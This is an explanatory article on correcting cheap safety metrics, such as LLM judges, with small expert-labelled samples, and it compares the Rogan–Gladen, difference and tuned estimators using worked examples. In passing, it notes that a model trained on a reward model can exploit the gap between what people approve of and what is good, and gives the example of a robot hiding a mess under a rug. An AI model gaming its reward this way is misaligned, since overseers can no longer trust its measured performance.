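# Using expensive ground truth on small samples to calibrate cheap safety metrics

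## The problem of safety measurements too costly to repeat

AI developers base safety decisions on measurements, such as how often a model gives harmful answers or how much it helps a novice with dangerous laboratory work. The most trustworthy measurements often require expert reviewers, weeks of experiments or a lot of computing, and few developers can afford to repeat them for every new model. They use cheaper substitutes instead, which introduce their own errors. One remedy is to take both the expensive and the cheap measurement on a small sample of items, then use the differences between them to correct the cheap measurement everywhere else. Survey statisticians developed the basic method in the 1930s, and several branches of AI safety research now use it under different names.

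Suppose a developer has collected 100,000 responses from a language model and wants to know what share of them are harmful. An automated judge (a language model or classifier that labels outputs in place of a human) can label all of them for very little money, but the budget covers expert labels for only 1,000. The quantity the developer wants to know, here the share of harmful responses, is the *target*. The experts' verdict is the *reference measurement*, the expensive measurement treated as correct, which many papers call ground truth or the gold standard. The judge's label is the *proxy*, and the 1,000 responses with both labels are the *validation sample*. A response that the experts would call harmful counts as a failure, so the target here is the *failure rate*. The reference measurement only has to be expensive relative to the proxy. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos,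 Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms weak rater and strong rater, and its strong rater can be a human expert or a larger AI model.

Two numbers describe the judge's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of true failures that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-failures that it leaves unflagged. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (Trevethan, 2017) argues that both terms should usually be used only to describe a test relative to a reference standard. If the true failure rate is 2%, the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%, then in a sample of 100,000 responses it flags 1,800 of the 2,000 failures and wrongly flags 4,900 of the 98,000 non-failures. The judge therefore flags 6.7% of responses, more than three times the true rate, and running it on a million responses would not bring that figure closer to 2%.

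The experts alone would not have this bias, but a random sample of 1,000 responses contains only about 20 harmful ones, and chance could easily make that 12 or 28. *Calibration* means using the validation sample to estimate and correct the proxy's error. Among the 1,000 responses that the experts read, the judge would have flagged about 49 of the 980 harmless ones and missed about 2 of the 20 harmful ones. From these errors, the developer could see why the judge's total is too high and roughly by how much.

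Machine-learning researchers also use "calibrated" in another sense. A classifier has calibrated probabilities if, among all the responses to which it assigns a 70% chance of being harmful, about 70% are harmful. If 2% of the 100,000 responses were harmful, a judge that assigned a probability of 2% to every response would have perfectly calibrated probabilities but would not help find the harmful ones. A developer can still get a good estimate of the failure rate from a judge with badly calibrated probabilities by measuring its average error and subtracting it. Confusion about probabilities is common in safety testing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks (standard test sets with a scoring rule) and found that 79% reduced safety to pass-or-fail rates, treating observed frequencies as if they were calibrated probabilities.

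### The same structure in other settings

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts, also has an exact measurement that takes a lot of compute and an estimate that takes much less. In activation patching, the exact method, the researcher replaces one component's activation (its numerical output) with its activation on a contrasting prompt, reruns the later layers and records how much the prediction changes. This takes a separate intervention for every component on every prompt, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) point out in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, and a large model may have billions of components to test. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once from gradients, the rates at which the prediction score changes with each activation. According to *AtP* (2024), it needs only two forward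 passes and one backward pass for a pair of prompts, but its estimates can be far from the effects that exact patching would find.

When developers train a language model on human preferences, the expensive measurement is a person's judgement of an answer. The cheap one is the score from a reward model, a second network that they fit to a limited set of human ratings and can query as often as training requires. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that even the human ratings record what people approve of, which is not always what is good, and that a model can exploit the difference.

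Developers can cheaply run a benchmark for dangerous capabilities on each new model, but a trial with people is expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) needed 153 novices and 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks to measure how much AI models helped with the steps of producing a virus. It reported a gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness.

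The amount of reference data a developer can get varies widely across these cases. Zhang and colleagues took 256 exact measurements in each layer they studied on a single prompt. Hong's trial had many participants but produced only one comparison for one generation of models, so a validation sample for calibrating benchmark scores against such trials would contain very few models.

### Origins in surveys, medicine and machine learning

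The problem of dividing a budget between a cheap and an expensive measurement came up in American household surveys. The Study of Consumer Purchases, a federal project of the 1930s, set out to record how families spent their money. This took long interviews, but asking a family about its income was quick. At a 1937 conference in Washington, Milton Friedman and Sidney Wilcox put the problem to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published a solution, called double sampling, the following year.

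The investigator first records the cheap variable for a large random sample of N families and sorts them into strata, such as income classes. The investigator then conducts the long interview with a small random subsample from each stratum, m families in all. The large sample provides an estimate of each stratum's share of the population, and the interviews provide an estimate of its average spending. The overall estimate is the average of the stratum averages, weighted by those shares. If the interviews are divided optimally among the strata, its variance is approximately a²/m + b²/N, where a is the share-weighted average of the standard deviations of spending within the strata, and b² measures how much average spending differs between strata. A cheap variable that predicts the expensive one well makes a small, so the remaining variance is mostly in the second term, which the investigator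 can reduce by collecting more cheap data.

Neyman's numerical examples show that double sampling does not always reduce variance for a given budget. When an interview cost only four times as much as the income question, double sampling gave a variance nearly 6% larger than spending the whole budget on interviews. When he made the interview forty times as costly and left the population unchanged, interviews alone had a variance more than 46% larger than double sampling. Double sampling also did better, by about 15%, when he kept the fourfold cost but moved the strata further apart.

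Variants followed. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, describes a 1946 design by Hansen and Hurwitz that sent a questionnaire by post and then interviewed a subsample of the people who had not replied. Other statisticians adapted double sampling to yes-or-no labels, where a fallible device classifies every unit and an exact one reclassifies a few. A developer with an automated judge is in the same situation. Machine-learning researchers arrived at similar formulas much later. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that prediction-powered inference, a popular recent method that averages the proxy over many items and corrects it with the errors in the validation sample, is algebraically the same as a survey estimator from 1976.

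Medical researchers added the validation study, which checks a diagnostic test against a better one. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, compared four chest X-ray techniques on some 1,200 people at a Veterans' Administration institution, and already treated sensitivity and specificity as the usual measures. He pointed out that a survey that needs only the number of sick people can tolerate some errors, because missed cases and false alarms partly cancel, while a screening programme has to find the individuals. Similarly, the automated judge's 200 misses cancel 200 of its 4,900 false alarms, which makes the total slightly more accurate but doesn't help the people who receive those 200 responses. Yerushalmy also noted that such studies are circular, because grading the tests requires knowing who is sick, and only the tests can reveal that.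 Researchers usually dealt with this by choosing one technique as the standard and assuming it was correct.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) contains an influential early statement of the problem in AI safety. One of its five problems, scalable oversight, concerns a designer who can evaluate the true objective, but only infrequently. In the paper's example, a user would ideally spend a few hours inspecting an office that a robot has cleaned, but in practice the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The paper proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a formal version of the problem. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on the reward from all of them. The rewards it sees may come from a random subset of episodes, or the agent may request them for the episodes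 it would learn most from. An agent that ignored the unlabelled episodes would generally learn very slowly. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an important subtask is to find proxies that predict the reward and to learn the conditions under which they are valid.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) later described this problem of sparse human feedback as a narrower version of the overall alignment problem. The feedback problem is harder than Neyman's in at least one respect. A robot rewarded for the absence of visible dirt may learn to push the mess under the rug, whereas using a family's income to predict its spending does not change the income.

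### Four premises

The case for calibrating on a small sample is an argument with four premises:

1. The proxy carries enough information about the reference measurement to save expensive labels.
2. The validation sample represents the population that the target describes.
3. The relation between proxy and reference measurement is stable, so that errors seen in the validation sample recur wherever the developer applies the correction.
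4. The reference measurement captures what matters.

If all of these premises hold, combining many cheap measurements with a few expensive ones gives a better estimate of the target than spending the same money on expensive ones alone. If the proxy carries too little information, the developer wastes some money, but if any other premise fails, the corrected estimate can be wrong without any sign of it in the data.

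How informative a cheap metric must be depends on the quantity being estimated, and high accuracy figures can mislead. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, in their method, the weak rater is not worth using if its mean squared error exceeds a limit slightly below the variance of the strong rater's labels. How far below depends on what the two raters cost. The judge in the example is well over this limit. Its labels differ from the experts' on 5,100 of the 100,000 responses, a mean squared error of 0.051, while expert labels with a 2% failure rate have a variance of only 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. Despite the judge's 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a developer who gave its labels full weight would get a less precise estimate than from the expert labels alone, because false alarms far outnumber the rare failures. The tuned estimators that Mozer discusses recover some of the judge's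 value by giving its labels less weight.

The classic warning about representative samples comes from Italy in the 1920s, when the statistical office wanted to clear out old census records and keep a sample for future studies. Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample's averages on selected characteristics would match the national ones. Those averages matched very well, but almost everything else they checked, including the spread of the characteristics and the correlations between them, differed sharply from the country as a whole. In 1934 Neyman proposed selecting at random within strata instead, and *Sample survey theory and methods* credits him with laying the foundations of probability sampling. The sample does not have to match the population's makeup, provided that every item has a known, non-zero *inclusion probability*, the chance that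 it is chosen for the reference measurement. A developer who sends the experts only the responses the judge has flagged gives all the others an inclusion probability of zero, and will never learn how many failures the judge misses.

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes sensitivity and specificity as generally considered stable for a given test, while the share of positive results that are correct changes with how common the disease is. In the example, 27% of the judge's flags are correct. If the next batch of responses had a failure rate of 10%, two thirds of the flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity, so a developer who reused the 27% would badly undercount failures. Sensitivity and specificity may also change when a new model writes in a different style or when training rewards whatever the judge approves of. Such a change over time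 in how the proxy relates to the reference measurement is called *drift*, and more labels from the old population do not help with it. Mozer makes a similar point about comparisons between groups. If the proxy's average error differs between two groups and the analyst applies one pooled correction to both, the estimated difference between them stays biased however large the validation sample is.

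The reference measurement can itself be unreliable, as Yerushalmy's study of X-ray readers shows. Five experts read the same 1,256 films in the format usually treated as the standard, and one found 50 positive cases while another found 100. One reader who went through those films twice missed in the first round 22% of the cases he called positive in the second. Yerushalmy concluded that such a study has to choose a standard reader as well as a standard technique. Even when experts agree, they may all be labelling something other than the harm that concerns the developer. For example, Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

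## Correcting a cheap metric's error with a labelled sample

A developer can use a validation sample to correct an automated judge in several ways, which react differently to chance and fail in different circumstances. Suppose that 5% of 100,000 responses are harmful, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96. It flags 4,000 of the 5,000 harmful responses and 3,800 of the 95,000 harmless ones. The developer sees only the total, a flag rate of 7.8%, and sends a random 1,000 of the responses to experts. If the sample matches the whole collection exactly, the counts are:

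| | Experts say harmful | Experts say harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge flags | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Judge passes | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The simplest estimate uses only the expert labels. The experts called 50 of 1,000 responses harmful, so the estimated failure rate is about 5%. In a real sample the count would vary by chance, and the standard error measures how far this variation typically moves the estimate from the true rate. For a share θ estimated from m random labels, the standard error is the square root of θ(1 − θ)/m, which here is 0.69 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, from 3.6% to 6.4%. Using the judge as well is only worthwhile if it brings the standard error below 0.69 percentage points.

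### Working backwards from the error rates

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the classic correction in 1978, for epidemiologists who wanted to know how common a disease was but had only an imperfect screening test. The flag rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

flag rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the failure rate θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

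θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The developer estimates sensitivity as 40/50 (80%) and specificity as 912/950 (96%) from the validation sample. The numerator is the flag rate minus the rate expected if every response were harmless, or 7.8% − 4% = 3.8%. The denominator, 0.76, is the number of percentage points the flag rate rises when the failure rate rises by one point. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate. Dividing 0.038 by 0.76 gives an estimated failure rate of 5%.

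Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, brought this estimator to language-model judges and worked out its uncertainty. The paper appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Its starting point is that developers commonly report the raw share of responses a judge approves, usually with no confidence interval. An interval computed from the raw share alone would be misleading too, because more judged responses would narrow it without reducing the bias. Lee and colleagues therefore count the uncertainty from both datasets. With n judged responses, and m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses in the validation sample, the variance is approximately

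[flag rate × (1 − flag rate)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

The first term comes from the large pool and is almost zero here. About four fifths of the total comes from the second term, the uncertainty about specificity, because a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to 95,000 harmless responses. Dividing by J² then multiplies the total by 1.7. The standard error is 0.88 points, which is worse than the 0.69 from the expert labels alone.

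This happens because the formula uses the expert labels only to estimate how the judge errs. The developer has 100,000 verdicts from the judge in addition to the same 1,000 labels, but the formula makes no use of the fact that 50 of the 1,000 randomly chosen responses were harmful, which is direct evidence of the overall rate of harmful responses.

Lee and colleagues derived when their method has a lower variance than using the same human labels directly. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q and the pool is very large, the condition is

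θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²

No failure rate satisfies the condition unless q is above about 0.854. With q = 0.9, the failure rate must lie between 17% and 83%. At a failure rate of 5%, the judge would need a sensitivity and specificity of about 96%. Many failures that concern safety researchers have rates below 5%, so the Rogan–Gladen estimator will often be the less precise choice for a developer with a fresh random sample.

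Lee and colleagues calculate the confidence interval with a standard adjustment for small counts. They add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data behind each of the two error rates, make a similar addition for the flag rate, and shift the interval's centre slightly. In the running example, the interval is about 3.3% to 6.8%.

They also propose a more efficient way to divide the labels between the two kinds of response. A small pilot sample, such as ten responses of each kind, gives rough error rates, and a formula then uses these to set the ratio of m₀ to m₁. This shortened the intervals in their simulations. In the running example, the formula would put about 160 harmful responses in the sample instead of 50, but the standard error would stay close to 0.88 because most of the uncertainty comes from the harmless responses. The plan may also be hard for a developer to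 carry out, since nobody knows which responses the experts will call harmful before the experts read them.

### Adding the average error back

The second approach is the basic form of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which does not need sensitivity and specificity at all:

estimate = average judge label in the pool + average of (expert label − judge label) in the sample

In the sample, the judge missed 10 harmful responses and flagged 38 harmless ones, so its estimate of the harmful rate was too high by (38 − 10)/1,000, or 2.8 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 7.8% − 2.8% = 5%.

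Survey statisticians call this method the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges the older name for the case of an average and extends the method to medians and other quantiles, regression coefficients and many other quantities. A developer could use it to estimate the median severity of harmful responses, for example. The paper calls the correction the rectifier. Its confidence intervals are valid however bad the predictions are, because bad predictions only make the measured error larger and more variable.

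The guarantee holds only if the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population, or differ in a way that the analyst can model, and the predictions don't depend on the labelled data. If an engineer rewrote the judge's prompt until the judge agreed with the experts on these 1,000 responses, its errors there would understate its errors on the other 99,000. Mozer describes a remedy, cross-prediction, for cases where researchers train the predictor on the labelled data. It splits the sample so that no item helps to train the predictor that scores it.

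The variance of the difference estimator also has two parts:

variance of (expert label − judge label)/m + variance of the judge label/n

The second part is again tiny. The first depends on the variance of the judge's error. The judge disagrees with the experts on 48 responses per 1,000, and the variance of its error is 0.048 − 0.028² = 0.0472. The variance of the expert labels is almost the same, at 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the standard error is 0.69 points, as it was before the developer ran the judge.

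If its verdicts are taken at face value in place of expert labels, the judge is hardly better than a program that passes every response. The judge's verdicts match the experts' labels 95.2% of the time, and the program's would match 95.0% of the time. Putting the program's verdicts into the formula gives 0% plus an average error of 5%, which is the estimate from the expert labels alone.

Mozer points out that the right variance also depends on the question. If the developer wants to know about only these 100,000 responses, they can multiply the variance by 1 − m/N, a correction from survey theory in which N is the size of the whole collection. The factor is 0.99 here, which makes no practical difference, but with 1,000 labels from a collection of 2,000 it would halve the variance. The correction doesn't apply if the developer wants to know how the model behaves on prompts of this kind in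 general, because the collection is then itself a sample.

### Giving the proxy a weight

The judge is more useful than this result suggests. The difference estimator treats each flag as a whole failure, when only 40 of the 78 flags in the sample are correct. The third estimator gives the judge's labels a weight λ:

estimate = average expert label + λ × (flag rate in the pool − flag rate in the sample)

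The estimator adjusts the rate found by the expert labels for chance differences between the sample and the pool. If the judge flags 8.8% of the sample but only 7.8% of the pool, the sample probably contains too many harmful responses, and the estimate should come down. The weight λ sets the size of this adjustment. With λ = 0 the estimator uses the expert labels alone, and with λ = 1 it is the difference estimator. Machine-learning researchers call the version with the best weight PPI++, and survey statisticians call it the generalised regression estimator.

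How far it should come down depends on how many additional harmful responses usually accompany an additional flag. The best weight is the covariance of the two labels divided by the variance of the judge's label, or 0.0361/0.0719 = 0.50. The sample counts give the same figure more directly. Among flagged responses 51% are harmful, among the rest 1%, and the difference is 50 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the two calculations always agree for yes-or-no labels. (Their exact formula also shrinks the weight slightly when the pool is not much larger than the sample.)

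Adding up the squared errors over the 1,000 responses shows the gain. With a weight of zero, each of the 50 harmful responses contributes 1, for a total of 50. With a weight of one, each of the 48 disagreements contributes 1, for a total of 48. With a weight of one half, the estimator is off by one half on each of the 78 flagged responses, whether or not they are harmful, and by 1 on each of the 10 misses, so the total is 78 × 0.25 + 10 = 29.5. After a small adjustment for the averages, this gives a standard error of 0.54 points and a 95% interval from about 3.9% to 6.1%. The variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the estimate from expert labels alone, where ρ, the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts', is 0.62. This correlation also limits the savings, however many responses the judge labels.

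The variance is a parabola in λ, with its lowest point at the best weight. When that weight is 0.50, as here, the variance is the same at λ = 0 (experts alone) and λ = 1 (the untuned judge), so adding the untuned judge made no difference. If the best weight is below 0.50, adding the untuned judge makes the estimate less precise than using the experts alone. In the earlier example with a 2% failure rate, the judge's best weight is only 0.27. With 1,000 labels, the standard error would be 0.44 points for the experts alone, 0.70 for the untuned difference estimator and 0.39 for the tuned one.

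The table shows how two unlucky samples change each estimator's result in the running example. In the first, the experts receive 60 harmful responses instead of 50, and the judge flags 48 of them. The second has the usual 50 harmful responses but 48 false alarms instead of 38. The weight stays at 0.50.

| Estimator | Expected counts | Ten more harmful responses | Ten more false alarms | Standard error (points) |
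| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert labels alone | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 0.69 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.0% | 4.9% | 3.7% | 0.88 |
| Difference (PPI) | 5.0% | 5.2% | 4.0% | 0.69 |
| Tuned (PPI++) | 5.0% | 5.6% | 4.5% | 0.54 |

The estimate from expert labels alone is sensitive to the number of harmful responses in the sample and unaffected by false alarms, and the reverse is true of the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Their errors are nearly independent, so averaging the two should reduce the error, and the tuned estimator in effect does this. Weighting each by its precision gives 62% of the weight to the expert labels and 38% to Rogan–Gladen. The average is then 5.6% in the first unlucky sample and 4.5% in the second, with a standard error of 0.54 percentage points. Chen and colleagues derive a variance formula for the maximum-likelihood estimate, which fits the failure rate and both error rates to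 all the data together, and that formula reduces to the variance of this average.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the weight from the same 1,000 labels. The corrected estimate is exactly unbiased only if the weight is chosen independently of those labels, but survey statisticians know that the bias from estimating the weight disappears as the sample grows.

### Tests on simulated and real judges

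Lee and colleagues tested whether their intervals contain the true share of correct answers as often as they should. They simulated a judge that was right about 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and varied the true share from 0 to 100% in 21 steps. Each run had 1,000 judged answers and 200 with human labels, and they repeated each setting 10,000 times. Intervals based on the raw judge score almost never contained the true share, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled. The corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every value.

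They then used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The goal was to estimate each model's win rate, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and the human votes as the reference measurement. For six models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, they used a random 10% of the votes to correct the judge and the other 90% to check the result, repeating this 100 times. The correction brought the average bias close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate two models of similar quality.

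In a paper for the same conference, Chen and colleagues compared the available corrections to find which gives the narrowest valid interval. For yes-or-no labels in large samples, the tuned estimator ranks first, with the lowest variance that any regular method can achieve without further assumptions. The difference estimator ranks second and Rogan–Gladen last, except that these two tie when the judge is perfect.

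Their simulations tested this with weak judges and few labels. Each run had 2,000 responses, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. True rates ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judges' sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, the tuned intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of the difference estimator. When both were 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones, because J was only 0.2 and the formula divides the variance by J squared. With 20 labels, Rogan–Gladen was also noticeably biased. A sample that small may contain only about three positive cases, too few to estimate sensitivity well.

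Chen and colleagues also used newer Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and a random 10% of the votes served as the validation sample. Neither judge predicted the votes well, with J between about 0.14 and 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the average width of the 90% intervals was 0.27 to 0.30 for the tuned estimator, 0.35 to 0.44 for the difference estimator and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, which is wide enough to cover nearly every possible win rate. Uncorrected scores did even worse in some cases, because their intervals never contained the true rate.

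The test is strong evidence against using Rogan–Gladen with a poor judge and a few dozen labels, but weaker evidence that the judges were worth using. By the usual formula, a plain average of the 41 to 49 human votes in each validation sample would have a 90% interval roughly 0.23 to 0.26 wide, about as narrow as any in the comparison. The theory also predicts little or no gain from adding judges with such low values of J. The main benefit of tuning here was that it gave the judges too little weight to make the estimates worse.

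Many judges give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and a single weight may not be enough for these. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted responses into categories 1, 2 and 3, and raised the true average quality of the third category from 3 to 9. All the corrected intervals remained valid. The narrowest came from estimating the average quality of each category separately (or fitting a flexible curve), because no single multiple of the judge's score could match the gap between 2 and 9. Rogan–Gladen does not extend easily to continuous quality scores without further assumptions about how scores relate to the truth.

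### What each correction needs to stay constant

The two conference papers make different recommendations, although their mathematics does not conflict. Lee and colleagues accept that PPI can have lower variance, but prefer Rogan–Gladen because, unlike the alternatives, it remains unbiased when the true rate differs between the validation sample and the responses being tested. Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled responses are a random subset of the same pool and leave changes between populations to future work. The lay summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* accordingly describes PPI as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same labelling budget.

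Lee and colleagues expect a difference because human labels are expensive, so a developer may collect them once and keep using them while new responses arrive in batches with different failure rates. Suppose the next 100,000 responses are 10% harmful and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. The judge now flags 11.6% of them. If the developer corrects this flag rate with the old validation sample, Rogan–Gladen gives (0.116 − 0.04)/0.76 = 10%, which is correct. The difference estimator gives 11.6% − 2.8% = 8.8%. The tuned estimator, which was the most precise on the first batch, gives 6.9%.

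Each method reuses different quantities from the old sample. Rogan–Gladen uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The difference estimator uses the judge's average error, which has changed from −2.8 points to −1.6 because the judge now misses more harmful responses and has fewer harmless ones to flag by mistake. The tuned estimator uses the share of flagged responses that are harmful and the share of passed responses that are harmful. The first share has risen from 51% to 69%.

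A simulation by Lee and colleagues shows the same pattern. They fixed the share of correct answers in the test data at 50% and varied the share in the validation sample from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator stayed unbiased throughout, while the other estimators were biased whenever the two shares differed. The simulation held the judge's sensitivity and specificity constant, so it shows what follows from that assumption but not whether real judges satisfy it.

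This disagreement had already come up in government statistics. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks such as counting houses with solar panels from aerial photographs, where an office labels a test set once and then publishes figures every month or quarter. It compares Rogan–Gladen, under another name, with an estimator that multiplies the numbers of flagged and unflagged items by the share of each that was positive in the test set. For yes-or-no labels, the second estimator is equivalent to the tuned estimator. Earlier work had proved that it always has the lower mean squared error if the test set is a random sample of the current population.

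Meertens and colleagues show that once the true rate changes, this estimator has a bias that more labels from the old population do not remove, while the bias of Rogan–Gladen shrinks as the test set grows. If neither sensitivity nor specificity exceeds 90%, the estimator misses at least 36% of the change. In the running example it misses 62%, which is also the share of the variance that the judge leaves unexplained, so a better judge reduces both. The judge's accuracy, the true rate, the number of labels and the size of the change determine which method has the lower total error. By their formulas, the two methods break even in the example when the failure rate changes by about 1.1 percentage points. For smaller changes, the tuned estimator's precision outweighs its bias.

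This comparison still assumes constant sensitivity and specificity. Meertens and colleagues defend that assumption when the true category causes the features the classifier sees, as a disease causes symptoms. The assumption is less obviously right for language models, because experts decide whether a response is harmful by reading it. A batch with more borderline medical questions could easily produce more false alarms. Lee and colleagues note that response length and style may affect a judge, and suggest estimating its error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in error rates, which is a particular danger when a developer reuses one correction for several models.

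The developer cannot tell from the flag rate alone which assumption has failed. If the failure rate stayed at 5% but specificity fell from 0.96 to 0.92, the judge would also flag 11.6% of the new batch. Rogan–Gladen would again give 10%, now double the true figure, and the tuned estimate of 6.9% would be the closest of those that use the judge. The developer needs new expert labels to tell the two cases apart. Among flagged responses, 69% would be harmful if the failure rate had risen to 10%, and 34% if specificity had fallen, so labelling about fifty of them at random should usually be enough.

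## How many expensive labels a cheap metric saves

The first premise of calibration is that the proxy carries enough information to save expensive labels. How many it saves depends mainly on ρ, the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. With a very large pool of judged responses, the tuned estimator has 1 − ρ² times the variance of the estimate from expert labels alone. Since that variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the judge multiplies the value of each expert label by

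1/(1 − ρ²)

Alternatively, the developer can keep the original precision and buy fewer labels. The share saved is ρ².

| Correlation ρ | Value of each expert label | Labels saved at equal precision | Interval width with equal labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 9% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 25% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 49% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 81% | 44% |

In the running example, with a 5% failure rate, ρ² is about 0.38, so 1,000 expert labels combined with the judge's scores give about as precise an estimate as 1,600 expert labels alone. Because the formula squares the correlation, the judge's scores have to correlate very strongly with the expert labels before they can replace most of them.

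The pool of judged responses doesn't have to be very large. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the multiplier for a limited pool as 1/(1 − (1 − π)R²), where π is the share of the pool with expert labels and R² is the share of the variance that the auxiliary signals explain (ρ² if there is only one). If the developer ran the judge on 10,000 responses instead of 100,000, the 1,000 expert labels would give an estimate as precise as about 1,520 expert labels alone, instead of 1,610. The other 90,000 judge labels therefore add the equivalent of fewer than 100 expert labels. If the judge labelled only the 1,000 responses that the experts read, π would be 1 and the judge would not save any expert labels.

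### Early measurements on summaries and answers

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) tested the idea before language models were commonly used as judges. The researchers collected 10,000 human judgements of machine-written news summaries and answers to questions, and combined them with standard automatic metrics, most of which count the words a text shares with a reference text. They used essentially the tuned estimator, derived from a technique for reducing noise in simulations. It cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%.

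One cause was low correlation. For one question-answering system, human verdicts and ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, had a correlation of 0.31. At that correlation, the formula gives a saving of about 10% of the labels. ROUGE-L rarely gave a wrong answer a high score, but 56% of all the distinct answers in the study were correct answers that it scored below 0.5.

The other cause was disagreement among the human raters, which no metric can predict. Let γ be the variance between raters of the same item, divided by the variance between items. Chaganty and colleagues show that the multiplier is then

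(1 + γ)/(1 − ρ² + γ)

where ρ is now the correlation with the average opinion of many raters. (This agrees with the simpler formula, because noise lowers the metric's correlation with any single rating.) For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1, so even a perfect metric could only have doubled the value of each rating. They also asked people to correct the summaries and measured how much they changed. This lowered γ to 0.36 and raised the ceiling to about 3.8, but each judgement cost $0.40 instead of $0.15, and the amount of editing is not quite the same target as perceived quality.

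### The factor-of-two limit

Language models usually judge outputs better than word-overlap scores do, but the number of labels they can save is also limited. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) study evaluations in which every output passes or fails. They prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the reference measurement at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's outputs pass. Under those conditions, the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed for the same precision. They also prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same random sample and judge verdicts.

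The theorem is mainly about new models. On questions with a correct answer, the condition roughly means that the judge is no better at the task than the model it judges. This is often the case when developers use an existing model to evaluate a more capable one.

The factor of two follows from counting errors. Under the theorem's condition, the judge makes at least as many errors as the model has failures. The judge's errors are its misses plus its false alarms, and the model's failures are the judge's misses plus its correct flags. The judge therefore raises at least as many false alarms as correct flags, so at most half of its flags are correct. Algebra shows that, for any judge better than chance, ρ² is at most the share of its flags that are correct, which here means at most one half. The best judge that meets the condition would catch every failure and raise one false alarm for each.

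The judge in the running example makes 48 errors per 1,000 responses, compared with 50 failures, so it narrowly avoids the condition, but its multiplier is still only 1.6. In the earlier example with a 2% failure rate, the judge made 51 errors per 1,000 responses, compared with 20 failures. In that case, ρ² is about 0.23 and the multiplier is 1.3.

When failures are rare, this limit can apply even to an excellent judge. If fewer than 1% of responses are harmful, a judge that is right 99% of the time can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, even if it understands harm far better than the evaluated model does. The limit therefore matters in much of safety testing, not only when a weak judge evaluates a strong new model.

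A high agreement rate does not guarantee any saving. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any agreement rate from 50% up to but not including 100%, a judge can have no average error and still be useless. In the running example, a program that flagged 5% of responses at random would agree with the experts 90.5% of the time and report the correct failure rate on average, but its correlation with the expert labels would be zero.

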